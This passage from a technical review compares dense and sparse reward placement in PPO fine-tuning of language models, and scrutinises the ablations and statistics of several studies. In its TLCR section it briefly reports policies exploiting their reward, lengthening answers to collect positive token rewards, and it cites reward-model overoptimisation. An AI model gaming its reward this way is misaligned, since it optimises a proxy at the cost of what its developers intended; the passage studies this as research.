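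Much of the contrast probably comes from subtraction. RED rewards the *change* in the prefix score, so the total stays tied to the final score. The hybrid apparently uses the score itself at each segment boundary. In the four-unit example, the final score is 0.8 but the hybrid's rewards add up to 2.4, two-thirds of which comes from scores for unfinished text. Huang and colleagues found that prefix scores are mostly negative until the response ends. If the same holds here and normalisation doesn't remove it, each additional segment lowers the total reward and the policy earns the most by stopping early, which would explain the very short answers. The hybrid therefore shows that raw prefix scores make bad segment rewards, though a frozen reward model may still be able to supply good ones.

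### How much depends on scaling and spreading

Further tests on Phi-3-mini kept the segment reward model and changed how its scores entered PPO.

| Reward in PPO | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence reward | 27.05 | 29.07 | 2,164 | 31.3 |
| Segments, full method | 31.05 | 34.53 | 2,257 | 34.0 |
| Segments, no normalisation | 19.64 | 24.10 | 2,446 | 29.9 |
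| Segments, one mean and deviation for all | 17.34 | 22.11 | 2,420 | 31.3 |
| Segments, mean and deviation of final segments | 20.30 | 24.72 | 2,551 | 29.2 |
| Segments, reward on each segment's last token | 25.98 | 34.53 | 2,666 | 39.1 |
| Segments, full reward repeated on every token | 26.34 | 23.48 | 1,795 | 23.0 |

With any of the three simpler normalisers, the segment method scores between 17% and 20% on length-controlled AlpacaEval, well below the sequence reward and close to the untrained model's 18.89%. The drop is smaller on Arena-Hard, where one of the three ties with the sequence reward. Changing the normaliser can therefore shift the main result by up to 13.7 points, more than three times the segment method's lead over the sequence reward. A study that tried segment rewards with only a simpler normaliser would have concluded that they reduce performance.

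In theory, this effect is surprisingly large. Over evenly spaced positions, $\log p$ averages about −1, so subtracting Mean(p) from all $T$ segments removes a total of roughly $T(b_\mu - w_\mu)$. Subtracting one overall mean from every segment removes about the same amount. If we ignore the division by the standard deviation, the two normalisers give responses of equal length nearly the same total reward and differ mainly in how much they subtract from early and late segments. This difference barely changes which policy is best, and an accurate critic would learn the offset at each position and cancel it. Either the critic did not learn these offsets well, or dividing by a position-dependent standard deviation matters a great deal. Both explanations concern the training set-up rather than the information in the segment scores.

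The study comes closest to isolating density when it tests spreading the reward within a segment. The full method divides each segment's reward evenly over its tokens, while one variant puts it all on the segment's last token. Both runs use the same reward model, normaliser and formula for the total reward. Spreading the reward raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 25.98% to 31.05%, left the raw win rate unchanged, and lowered the Arena-Hard win rate from 39.1% to 34.0%. The answers without spreading were 18% longer, so whether spreading helped depends on how much weight one gives to length. The variant without spreading beat the sequence reward by 7.8 points on Arena-Hard but scored slightly below it on length-controlled AlpacaEval.

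Yin and colleagues suggest that long, rambling responses contain a few very negative segments, and that surrounding those penalties with zeros dilutes them. Spreading a penalty across the segment's tokens gives the same total, so dilution can only work through the critic or through the lower weight on later rewards when λ is below 1. Repeating the full reward on every token makes a ten-token segment count ten times. In that version, the answers became much shorter and the Arena-Hard win rate fell below the starting model's 25.1%.

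### Sentence rewards without a critic

Qiu and colleagues ran a similar pair of hybrids with sentences as the unit. A separate segmentation model finds the sentence boundaries, and each sentence's reward is based on the change in the reward model's output over that sentence. The response score is a weighted sum of these changes, with weights learned through an attention layer. The weights are needed because equal weights would cancel the intermediate outputs and leave only the difference between the final output and the prompt's, which is essentially what an ordinary whole-response model gives.

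The policy is Llama 3.2 3B, and the reward models start from Llama 3.1 8B. The policy is trained with REINFORCE++, which keeps PPO's clipped update but has no critic. A token's advantage is the sum of the rewards from that token onwards, minus the KL penalty. The comparison with a sparse reward therefore shows what happens when no critic can distribute or correct the credit, and is not a comparison under PPO. The table gives the sentence-trained model's win rate against each alternative on AlpacaEval, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

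| Opponent | Raw | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 79.1 | 62.0 |
| Whole-response reward | 58.5 | 51.4 |
| Token rewards | 53.4 | 62.8 |
| Sentence model, reward only at the end | 55.8 | 53.4 |
| Whole-response model, differences at sentence ends | 76.5 | 59.5 |

The advantage over an ordinary whole-response reward almost disappears after correcting for length. The corrected win rate is 51.4%, which is less than one standard error (about 1.8 points for 805 prompts) from a tie. The sentence reward model was also more accurate on RewardBench, which may explain part of any remaining gain, so this result is weak support for sentence rewards.

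A more informative comparison uses the sentence model in both runs. One run gives the weighted sentence rewards at the sentence ends and the other gives their sum at the last token, so a response's total reward is the same either way. Placing the reward at sentence ends won 55.8% of the comparisons, or 53.4% after the length correction. With GPT-4o as the judge, the raw result was 52.5% wins to 46.7% losses. This points the same way as the segment hybrid results, which were harder to interpret because the total reward also changed. However, the effect is small, and every run used the same random seed. The attention weights are also calculated over the whole response, so a sentence's reward depends partly on later text, as with ABC.

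The last row of the table conflicts with the explanation that subtraction makes a whole-response model usable. Qiu and colleagues took differences, and the policy was still hardly better than the starting model. If the differences are unweighted, a token's advantage in this run is the final score minus the score of the prefix before the current sentence. That prefix score acts as a baseline, as in RED when λ = 1, so it adds noise without biasing the average update. With inaccurate prefix scores, the noise may be large enough to hide the signal. PPO's critic can learn to cancel such errors, which may be why differencing worked better for Li and colleagues. RED's results with RLOO, which like this run has no critic, were mixed.

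Averaging, the rule that Yin and colleagues use, had mixed results for sentences. A policy trained on averaged raw outputs won 40.1% of comparisons with the full sentence method, while a policy trained on a whole-response reward won 44.0%. In a version without a special marker at the end of each sentence, averaging beat the whole-response reward in 57.6% of comparisons, but this fell to 49.8% after the length correction.

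### Token rewards from other sources

In the earliest of these studies, Yang and colleagues trained a summarisation model to imitate reference summaries, giving more weight to the tokens that a learned reward model scored highly. They used PPO only as a baseline, with an automatic measure of overlap with the reference as its reward, so the study doesn't test PPO with dense rewards. On the XSum news dataset, their method reached a ROUGE-1 score (another overlap measure) of 33.6, compared with 31.8 for supervised training alone and 28.2 for PPO after supervised training. Since PPO made the supervised model worse, the gap between their method and PPO mostly reflects a weak baseline. Their ablation is better evidence because it changed only the reward. When they replaced the token rewards with a learned whole-sequence score, the advantage over the baselines largely disappeared.

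Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, obtain token rewards without training a separate token scorer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference comparisons directly, with no reward model and no sampling. The trained model implies a reward for each token, namely how much more probable it makes the token than the reference model does:

$$r_t = \beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

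Zhong and colleagues' method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), passes token-level rewards to PPO. RTO beat PPO with the usual end-of-sequence reward and KL penalty by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 on Arena-Hard. They also report that RTO matched PPO with one-eighth of the data and kept improving as they added more, while PPO levelled off early.

The theory behind DPO suggests that learning should be fast. If DPO has fitted the preferences perfectly, the log-ratio equals the token's advantage in the KL-regularised problem, so it already provides much of what the critic would otherwise have to learn during PPO. In practice, DPO has the same limitation as the averaging loss, because its training data constrain only the total over a response, not the individual terms.

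RTO also changes more than the placement of the reward. It adds a DPO training stage, and the total reward follows the DPO model's ranking of responses instead of the reward model's. If the token rewards were the only reward and the KL weight equalled $\beta_1$, the best policy would be the DPO model, and PPO could improve on it only with a different ratio of the two weights or an additional reward. The 7.5 points therefore combine any effect of DPO with any effect of dense placement. A run that gave the DPO model's summed reward at the last token would separate the two.

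Chen and colleagues test their Q-function Reward Model (Q-RM) mainly on maths problems. Its training loss is close to the averaging loss, with a fixed margin by which the preferred response has to win:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\bar Z(y_w) - \bar Z(y_l)\big] - m\Big),$$

where $\bar Z$ is the average of the model's token outputs and $m$ is a constant such as 2. PPO then uses the output for a token, standardised over the batch, in place of the usual advantage calculation. It subtracts the KL penalty and the critic's prediction and stops there. GAE plays no part, and the critic learns to predict only the current token's score instead of the reward still to come.

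Q-RM raised average first-attempt accuracy by 5.85 points over PPO with an outcome reward model, which scores only the finished solution. With REINFORCE instead of PPO, the gain was 4.70 points. Chen and colleagues also report that training converged in a twelfth as many steps on GSM8K. These comparisons change the reward model, the scaling of its outputs and the advantage estimator at the same time. In the setting Chen and colleagues highlight, a reward model built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 trains a 3-billion-parameter policy, so the token scores can contain much knowledge that the policy lacks.

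One of their observations does favour the placement of the reward over better ranking as the explanation for the gains. The outcome reward model was sometimes more accurate than Q-RM at choosing between finished responses, yet the policies trained with Q-RM were still better. This agrees with the results from the segment hybrids, in which the two reward models did equally well when the reward came only at the end.

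*TLCR* (2024) derives its token rewards from edits made by GPT-4. GPT-4 receives a preferred and a rejected answer and rewrites the rejected one with as few changes as possible. Tokens that GPT-4 removed or replaced count as negative, tokens it added count as positive, and the rest are neutral. A classifier learns to predict these labels, and its confidence, rescaled to between −1 and 1, is the reward for each token. The policy and the classifier both start from Llama-2-7B, and the KL weight is 0.1.

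Averaged over three seeds, the TLCR policy scored 5.04 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a two-turn chat benchmark that GPT-4 grades, compared with 4.68 for PPO with a sequence-level reward. GPT-4 also preferred TLCR's AlpacaEval answers to PPO's 77.2% of the time, with no correction for length. Its win rate was only 66.7% against ReMax, a sparse-reward method without a critic, so part of the margin over PPO may come from a weak PPO baseline.

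The gain could instead come from the extra information GPT-4 supplied. To test this, the study trained a sequence-level reward model on pairs of rejected answers and their GPT-4 rewrites, then ran ordinary PPO with it. That policy scored only 4.21. This result rules out the idea that the rewrites alone are enough to help any reward model, but the sequence-level model never received the token labels, which contain most of GPT-4's judgement.

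The sign of the rewards also mattered. Removing all negative token rewards made the policy write longer answers to collect more positive ones, while removing the positive rewards made its answers shorter. In both cases the policy drifted far from its starting point.

The study also scored the trained policies with the sequence-level reward model used to train the PPO baseline. The baseline averaged 4.28 and the TLCR policy 4.13. GPT-4 strongly preferred the TLCR policy even though it scored slightly lower on the original reward, so most of TLCR's gain came from rewarding something different rather than from optimizing the same reward more efficiently.

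## Stress tests and changes in the size of the rewarded unit

In Yin and colleagues' tests, token rewards usually beat a whole-response reward, and segment rewards beat both. Finer credit may therefore help only up to a point. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, defend that view and test it partly by pushing training towards failure. (They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues behind Q-RM.)

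### The argument for sentence-sized units

People judge text by its claims, its tone, or whether it follows an instruction, and these are mostly properties of sentences rather than single tokens. The comparisons used to train a reward model are coarser still, since raters choose between whole responses, and their choices are noisy. Splitting the resulting score over tokens therefore adds detail that the raters didn't supply. Chen and colleagues expect much of that detail to be noise and quirks of the reward model, which PPO then amplifies. They conclude that credit should go to sentences first, with only limited adjustment within each one.

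The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone, because a reward model can learn finer information from many comparisons of whole responses, as the segment method assumes. Experiments are needed to determine how much of that information is reliable for individual tokens.

### How S2T changes the update

S2T stands for sentence-to-token. Its first stage estimates how strongly each sentence affects the score. It deletes one word from the sentence, rescores the response, and repeats this for up to three words. A regression then relates the changes in score to the changes in the sentence's embedding (a vector that represents its meaning), which gives an influence vector $v_i$ for sentence $i$. A rule based on Nash bargaining, a game-theoretic method for dividing a joint gain, turns these vectors into shares. With $M_{ij} = v_i \cdot v_j$, it looks for positive coefficients $b_i$ such that

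$$b_i\,(Mb)_i = 1 \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \omega_i = \frac{(Mb)_i}{\sum_j (Mb)_j}.$$

The shares $\omega_i$ are positive and add up to 1. If the influence vectors are orthogonal, each share is proportional to the length of its vector. A sentence that lowered the score then gets the same share as one that raised it equally strongly.

In the second stage, a small network gives the tokens of each sentence positive weights that add up to 1. The network trains alongside the policy, without token-level labels.

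On paper, the product of a sentence's share, a token's weight and the response's score is a dense reward. The code does something else. It starts from one advantage for the whole response, $A_{\text{seq}}$, which is the score minus a baseline, and scales it for each token:

$$A_t = A_{\text{seq}}\left[(1-\kappa) + \kappa\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{w_t}{\bar w}\right)\right].$$

Here $w_t$ is the token's combined weight, $\bar w$ is the average weight in the response, and κ (λ in the paper, but unrelated to the λ in GAE) sets the strength of the adjustment. The adjustment changes each token's advantage without dividing the reward among tokens. If κ is 0.5 and the clip isn't active, a token with twice the average weight gets 1.5 times the response's advantage, and a token with almost no weight gets about 0.5 times.

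This weakens the theoretical case for the method, so the case for rewarding sentences has to rest on the experiments. Chen and colleagues argue that an end-of-sequence reward pushes most tokens in the same direction and that splitting the reward breaks this alignment. Under the formula above, every token still moves in the same direction, because the multiplier is never negative. They also argue that early tokens have noisier advantages under a sparse reward, citing a variance bound with the factor $\gamma^{2(T-t)}$. At γ = 1 that factor is the same for every token, and at lower values it is smaller for early tokens, so the bound doesn't support the claim.

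### Stability at the default settings

The policy is Gemma-2-9B, in which only small added matrices are trained, and the reward model has 2 billion parameters. Training uses PPO on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. The experiment compares plain PPO, full S2T, and two partial versions of S2T. The sentence-only version treats all tokens within a sentence alike, while the token-only version gives every sentence the same share of the reward and adjusts only the tokens.

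In the published training curves, the full method ended furthest from the reference model and with the highest reward, followed on both measures by token-only, sentence-only and plain PPO, in that order. Part of the gain in reward may therefore come from moving further from the reference model, and Chen and colleagues don't compare the methods at equal KL.

The order for KL is different when results are averaged over three seeds. The table covers the first 1,000 steps and steps 5,000 to 6,000, and shows KL and objective change in thousandths. Objective change is the average absolute change in PPO's objective from one logged step to the next. Reward variance measures how widely scores differ within an evaluation batch.

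| Credit | KL, early → late | Objective change, early → late | Reward variance, early → late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response (plain PPO) | 4.05 → 5.23 | 11.34 → 11.06 | 0.107 → 0.241 |
| Sentence-only | 3.72 → 6.19 | 1.32 → 8.70 | 0.270 → 0.405 |
| Token-only | 4.55 → 9.02 | 6.22 → 9.52 | 0.231 → 0.427 |
| Full S2T | 4.18 → 8.37 | 1.01 → 7.19 | 0.248 → 0.455 |

The token-only version drifts furthest in both windows, which supports the warning about fine credit. But its objective fluctuates less than plain PPO's, so finer credit is steadier than whole-response credit on that measure. Early in training, the two versions with sentence shares reduce the change in the objective by an order of magnitude, as Chen and colleagues report. They describe the late reduction the same way, but it is only 21% for sentence-only and 35% for full S2T.

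The methods rank in the opposite order on reward variance, with plain PPO lowest throughout. Chen and colleagues list reward variance as a stability measure for which lower is better, then attribute the increase over plain PPO to the evaluator rather than to unstable updates. They may be right, but most of the stability claim then rests on one measure.

The published uncertainties don't establish the ranking either. For sentence-only credit, the early objective change is 0.00132 ± 0.02201. This metric is an average of absolute changes, so none of the three seeds can have a negative value, and the standard deviation of three non-negative numbers can't exceed about 1.7 times their mean. The ± value is about 17 times the mean, so it can't be the standard deviation across seeds. It may be the variation between training steps, in which case the reader still doesn't know how much the seeds differed.

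The sentence-only KL figure is also uncertain. An ablation that appears to use the same configuration has the same objective change but an early KL of 5.72 thousandths instead of 3.72. One of these KL values is probably a typo. If the larger one is correct, the sentence-only version drifted more than any other early in training.

### Higher learning rates and the collapse of token methods

Chen and colleagues stress-tested the methods by raising the learning rate from its default of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to $5 \times 10^{-6}$, $8 \times 10^{-6}$ and $1 \times 10^{-5}$, and followed the first 500 updates. The token-only version drifted fastest at every rate and had the largest swings in prediction entropy. It often reached a higher objective, but with larger oscillations. The full method was smoother than token-only in all three tests.

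At the highest learning rate, plain PPO and sentence-only credit generally stayed closest to the reference model, while full S2T drifted more than either. So these tests indicate that token-only weighting is fragile when steps are large, but they give much less reason to think that a whole-response reward is fragile too.

In another test, Chen and colleagues changed the KL setting to 0.1, which they call a stricter constraint, although their default KL coefficient is 0.15. Drift fell in every version, and the token-only version still fluctuated most. If 0.1 is also a coefficient, the penalty was weaker than the default and doesn't explain the smaller drift.

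The researchers also tested the token network by training it in advance with the same data and reward model, then freezing it. This didn't improve stability and sometimes made early rewards more variable. They interpret this to mean that training is steadied by the limits on token weights, not by what the network has learned about tokens.

The most dramatic failure involved ABC and SCAR at a learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-5}$. Their training rewards oscillated, fell below zero and stayed negative for much of the run, while KL kept rising. ABC's KL also began to spike after about 450 steps. Two versions of S2T avoided this at the same learning rate. Chen and colleagues present this as an illustrative run, so it shows that such a collapse can happen but not how often. They compare ABC and SCAR only with S2T, so the comparison doesn't show whether plain PPO would have avoided the collapse.

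### Preferences and running time

At the default learning rate, the final models were much closer together. GPT-4o-mini and a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model each compared S2T's answers with those of the other methods:

| S2T against | GPT-4o-mini: win / tie / loss | Reward model: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 53.0 / 10.5 / 36.5 | 51.1 / 9.4 / 39.5 |
| ABC | 51.5 / 10.4 / 38.0 | 48.7 / 7.5 / 43.8 |
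| SCAR | 48.1 / 8.8 / 43.1 | 45.8 / 10.1 / 44.1 |
| Sentence-only | 54.5 / 10.1 / 35.4 | 49.5 / 5.9 / 44.6 |
| Token-only | 48.6 / 9.8 / 41.6 | 52.2 / 4.3 / 43.5 |

S2T leads SCAR by only 5.0 points with GPT-4o-mini and 1.7 with the reward model. SCAR can assign credit to single tokens, so these small leads are weak evidence that finer credit harms the final policy.

The ranking of units also depends on the evaluator. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, full S2T beat sentence-only by 19.1 points and token-only by 7.0, which suggests that token-only was better than sentence-only. With the reward model, full S2T beat sentence-only by 4.9 points and token-only by 8.7, which suggests the reverse. In a separate ablation against plain PPO, token-only led by 12.6 points, sentence-only by 9.4 and full S2T by 15.0. Sentence-sized credit may have been steadier, but these results don't show that it produced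 better answers than token-sized credit.

S2T also beat plain PPO with other models. With Gemma-2-2B as the policy and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, S2T won 58.1% of comparisons and lost 28.4%. With Qwen3-4B and a different reward model, it won 56.8% and lost 29.8%.

S2T is slower than plain PPO, however. On one A100 GPU, a PPO step took 11.67 seconds with plain PPO, 13.24 with ABC, 21.18 with S2T and 26.98 with SCAR. Most of S2T's extra time goes into rescoring responses after each deletion. Plain PPO could run about 1.8 times as many steps as S2T in the same time, but Chen and colleagues gave all methods the same number of steps.

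### Larger actions with the score still at the end

*MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) instead makes the unit larger without making the reward denser. It groups consecutive tokens into macro actions, usually five tokens long. The policy still writes one token at a time, but PPO calculates one advantage per group. Each group's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards, so the last group still receives the whole score. Any benefit therefore comes from fewer steps between the early text and the score.

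Grouping tokens greatly increases the share of the score that GAE passes directly to the start of a response. Chai and colleagues use λ = 0.95 for both methods, but MA-PPO, their version of PPO, multiplies the score by λ once per group instead of once per token. In their summarisation data, the preferred summaries average 35 tokens, or seven groups of five. At that length, the first token directly receives 0.95³⁴, or 17%, of the score under plain PPO, while the first group receives 0.95⁶, or 74%, under MA-PPO. Plain PPO with λ = 0.99 would give the first token 71%, so a run at that setting would be a natural control, but the paper doesn't report one.

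The policies in the main tests are Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 and human annotators compared the two methods' answers:

| Task and model | Reward-model score, PPO → MA-PPO | GPT-4: MA-PPO wins | People: MA-PPO wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 2B | 0.84 → 1.41 | 78% | 74% |
| Reddit summaries, 7B | 1.90 → 2.47 | 86% | 69% |
| Dialogue, 2B | 1.31 → 1.55 | 58% | 52% |
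| Dialogue, 7B | 1.05 → 1.24 | 72% | 56% |

Chai and colleagues describe the two summary gains as 68% and 30%, though both are 0.57 points on a scale with no natural zero.

Each win rate comes from only 50 prompts, so sampling alone can shift a result near 50% by about 14 points. The summarization results are well outside that range, but most of the dialogue results aren't. On a question-answering task, the 7B model's reward rose by just 0.05, and GPT-4 preferred its answers 64% of the time.

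MA-PPO also learned faster than plain PPO. On summaries, the 2B model needed about 1,700 updates with MA-PPO to match what plain PPO reached after 3,700. In dialogue, MA-PPO needed 3,100 updates against 5,100 for the 2B model, and 2,600 against 5,400 for the 7B model. Chai and colleagues report an overall speed-up of 1.7 to 2 times, with no extra computation. MA-PPO also scored higher throughout training with the 27B Gemma 2 model on summaries.

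Code generation can be checked without a judge, because the reward and the test both come from running the program. On a 5,000-problem test set, the 7-billion-parameter CodeGemma went from solving 6.98% of problems on the first attempt to 9.48%. The 2-billion-parameter model improved only from 4.92% to 5.45%, which could be noise.

Besides shortening the horizon, MA-PPO averages the critic's predictions within each group and clips the group's joint probability ratio. Five tokens that each become about 4% more likely are enough to reach the usual limit of 20%. In the 7B summary run, MA-PPO was unstable at a KL weight of 0.05, so Chai and colleagues lowered the weight to 0.01. They don't say whether they made the same change for plain PPO. If they didn't, the weaker penalty may explain part of the 7B gain. The instability is also evidence against any simple claim that larger units make training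 steadier.

The RLOO result also complicates the explanation. RLOO treats the whole response as one action, so λ doesn't weaken the score that early tokens receive. Yet it scored 0.81 on summaries with the 2B model, about the same as plain PPO. Giving early tokens the full score was evidently not enough to beat plain PPO in that run. The critic or the group-level clipping may also have mattered.

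Chai and colleagues also varied the group size, using 3, 5 or 10 tokens or the entire response. Every size earned more reward than plain PPO on both summaries and dialogue. Treating the entire response as one group earned the most reward on summaries, but GPT-4's ratings favoured groups of five tokens. In an example about an overweight cat, the single-group summary is a 74-word run-on sentence that contradicts itself about the second cat's weight. The plain PPO summary is 35 words long. The reward model may have scored detail highly at the expense of readability.

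Grouping tokens by grammar made little difference. On summaries, groups that followed a parser's phrases scored 1.37, against 1.40 for fixed groups of five tokens, and both won 78% of GPT-4's comparisons. In dialogue, the parsed groups scored slightly higher, at 1.64 against 1.55. If credit assignment worked best with units that people recognise, the arbitrary five-token groups should have done clearly worse. However, these groups are units of action, not of reward, so the result is only indirect evidence on whether to reward sentences.

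### Why dense rewards looked steadier on long responses

ABC collapsed at a high learning rate, but in the forced-length test by Chan and colleagues, ABC and equal shares stayed stable on long film reviews while sparse runs often failed. The two experiments strain training in different ways. Long responses make the score fade more, a problem that dense rewards reduce. A high learning rate makes each noisy update larger, which does more harm when a method places much of the credit on a few tokens.

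Chen and colleagues object to distinctions between tokens that the preference data can't support. Equal shares of the reward don't rank the tokens, so their stability in the film-review test is compatible with that objection.

ABC was stable in one study and collapsed in the other, so the rewarded unit alone can't explain the difference. Film-review sentiment often depends on individual words, and a sentiment classifier can probably assign credit to individual words more reliably than a model of helpfulness and harmlessness can. Chan and colleagues' KL penalty also grew when the policy drifted too far, whereas Chen and colleagues list one coefficient. An adaptive penalty might have limited the drift before ABC collapsed.

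S2T doesn't test whether a denser reward helps on long responses, because its formula gives every token a multiple of the whole response's advantage. Testing the proposed reconciliation would require comparing plain PPO, equal shares and token-weighted shares at several response lengths and learning rates. If the reconciliation is right, training with equal shares should stay stable both on long responses and at the learning rate where ABC and SCAR collapsed.

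## KL penalty, advantage estimation and critic as rival explanations

Response length and learning rate changed how dense and sparse runs compared, although neither determines which tokens deserve credit. The KL penalty, the λ in advantage estimation and the critic could also change the comparison. Using identical settings for both runs doesn't remove the problem, because a setting that works for many small rewards may not work for a single large one.

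### Equal β, unequal drift

Two runs with the same total reward for each response and the same KL weight β have the same optimal policy. If they finish at different distances from the reference model, at least one has not reached that policy.

On the Nectar chat prompts, Li and colleagues used β = 0.02 for both RED and plain PPO. With LLaMA-7B, RED averaged a reward of 3.345 on the training prompts and PPO averaged 2.156. RED therefore did better on the reward-minus-penalty objective that both runs were maximising, unless its KL exceeded PPO's by more than 59 nats (the reward gap of 1.19 divided by β). PPO's reward had also levelled off while RED's was still rising, so the sparse-reward run was probably stuck rather than settled at an optimum with lower KL.

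That makes RED the better optimiser in this test, but it doesn't explain why or show that RED's text is better. To compare text quality, one would save checkpoints throughout both runs and compare those with the same KL. Chan and colleagues compared training reward this way. Li and colleagues did not compare RED with PPO at equal KL, and Yin and colleagues report no KL values for their trained models. In the S2T study, where the full method drifted furthest, Chen and colleagues note that sentence-only credit earned more reward at a smaller KL than token-only credit in early and middle training. That comparison does not include plain PPO.

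An equal-KL comparison also needs a measure of quality other than the training reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, varied the KL weight in PPO and used a larger reward model as a stand-in for human preferences. At a given KL, a penalty raised the policy's training reward but did not measurably improve its score from the larger model. They warn that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters.

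Li and colleagues restrained the policy in RED's runs with both a KL penalty and an imitation loss that pulls it toward the supervised answers. On Nectar and TL;DR, the imitation loss had a weight of 8 for LLaMA-7B and 1 for LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. RED's largest gain in reward over PPO on Nectar was with LLaMA-7B. A weak learning signal would be least able to offset the larger weight, so the imitation loss may have limited the sparse run. It can't fully explain the gains, because RED also clearly raised the reward for LLaMA3-8B on Nectar and for Qwen2.5-7B on summaries, where the weight was 1. Repeating the LLaMA-7B runs with a lower weight would test this explanation.

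### Why the same β can restrain a sparse run more

The KL penalty is already a dense reward because PPO applies it at every token. When λ is below 1, the advantage estimate for an early token gives much less weight to an end-of-sequence score than to the penalties at and just after that token, which keep nearly full weight.

In a hypothetical example, a 200-token response scores 3, β is 0.02, λ is 0.95, the critic outputs zero, and the KL term averages 0.1 nats per token. The table shows how much of each quantity enters the advantage of a token 100 places before the end.

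| Placement of the score | From the score | From the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| End of sequence | 0.018 | −0.040 |
| Equal shares | 0.298 | −0.040 |

These figures are hypothetical. The penalty is more than twice the reward signal in the sparse run, but less than a seventh of it in the run with equal shares. The sparse run therefore trains its early tokens mainly to stay close to the reference model, even though β is the same in both runs. A good critic would correct this by predicting the score, and at λ = 1 the score would outweigh the penalty in both runs.

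This could explain why RED's KL rose so steeply early in training. It also means lowering β in the sparse run might recover part of RED's gain. Neither Li and colleagues nor the other three studies report such a test.

### Fixed and adaptive penalties

Both a fixed and an adaptive KL weight β can affect a comparison between two runs. With a fixed β, the runs have the same objective but can drift from the reference model by different amounts. An adaptive β is adjusted to bring both runs toward the same target drift, but their objectives then differ whenever their β values do.

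Chan and colleagues used an adaptive β that started at 0.2 with a KL target of 6. They built on TRL, an open-source training library, whose rule after each batch is

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta\left[1 + \frac{n}{H}\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\text{KL}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}} - 1,\; -0.2,\; 0.2\right)\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of responses in the batch and $H$ is a horizon that sets how fast β may change. The published settings don't list $H$. At TRL's default of 10,000, a batch of 16 responses can change β by at most 0.032%, and doubling it would take more than 2,000 batches. The penalty was then adaptive in name but close to fixed over a short run. This would also make it a poor explanation for why ABC stayed stable in that study and collapsed in the S2T study.

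### A penalty in the reward or in the loss

Chan et al., Li et al. and Yin et al. all subtract the KL term from the reward before they compute advantages. The penalty therefore enters the critic's value estimates and GAE, so a token's advantage also reflects the KL penalties on later tokens. Many recent critic-free algorithms instead add a KL estimate directly to the loss and differentiate it. The two methods can behave differently at the same KL coefficient β.

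Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to a sampled token. The table shows how each common KL estimate behaves at a single token when the samples come from the current policy.

| Estimate placed in the loss | Average value | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| $\log(p/q)$ | KL of the policy from the reference | Zero |
| $\tfrac12[\log(p/q)]^2$ | Approximately that KL, for small drift | Gradient of that KL |
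| $q/p - 1 - \log(q/p)$ | KL of the policy from the reference | Gradient of the KL in the opposite direction |

Differentiating the top row's estimate, $\log(p/q)$, gives the gradient of $\log p$, which averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. The bottom estimate does restrain the policy, but by penalising it for giving too little probability to tokens that the reference model favours. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found such errors in several open-source projects and papers. They also point out that a token-by-token loss gives only part of the gradient, because it ignores how one token affects the policy's drift from the reference model on later tokens.

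*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) trained language models with several KL estimators, placing the penalty in either the reward or the loss. It found that configurations with biased gradients could make training unstable, while those with unbiased gradients did better both on the training tasks and on others. A dense-reward gain measured with the penalty in the reward might therefore change in size if the penalty were in the loss.

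### Reward scale changes the effective β

Multiplying the reward by a constant $c$ has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the KL coefficient $\beta$ by $c$, since $cR - \beta\,\text{KL}$ equals $c\,(R - \tfrac{\beta}{c}\text{KL})$. The effect of a change in reward scale can therefore be mistaken for a benefit of dense reward.

ABC's unmixed formula doubles the total reward, so a β of 0.2 is effectively 0.1. Chan and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by using the mixed formula.

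The segment method has a larger mismatch. Its reward model learns from the average of the segment scores, but PPO maximises their sum, and β stays at 0.01 in every run. With the entropy cutoff Yin and colleagues used for the Phi models, segments average about 10 tokens. The segment-trained Phi-3-mini's Arena-Hard answers average 593 tokens, or roughly 60 segments. Under the normalised sequence reward, a response one standard deviation above the mean gets a reward of 1. If each of 60 segments is 0.1 standard deviations above its own mean, the rewards add up to 6. For those two responses, the KL penalty in the segment run would be a sixth as strong relative to the reward.

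The actual ratio depends on how the segment scores vary together, which Yin and colleagues don't report. But the same mismatch affects their most informative hybrid, in which the segment model's average score is given once, at the end. The full segment method beat that hybrid by 3.9 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval, and its weaker effective penalty could account for some of the difference. Running the hybrid at several lower values of β would show how much.

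Standardising the advantages afterwards doesn't solve this problem, because the reward and the penalty have already been added together and rescaling changes both by the same factor.

Scale also affects how fast the critic can learn. PPO code often limits how far the critic's forecast may move in one batch, and Chan and colleagues set that limit at 0.2 for every method. Film-review scores reached about 8, so a critic that starts near zero needs about 40 batches to forecast them. In a sparse run, it has to reach 8 at every token. When the reward is split equally across tokens, the average target is only 4, because less reward remains as the response goes on, so the same limit slows the sparse run's critic more. Yin and colleagues set a slightly looser limit for token and segment rewards, but they don't report what the change contributed.

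### Varying λ while the score stays at the end

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian et al., 2024) provides the most direct evidence on λ, and argues that PPO includes components that language-model fine-tuning doesn't need. PPO's designers worked with policies that start from random weights, where noisy gradients can ruin training. A fine-tuned language model already concentrates most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so the noise does less harm and the bias from a low λ may matter more.

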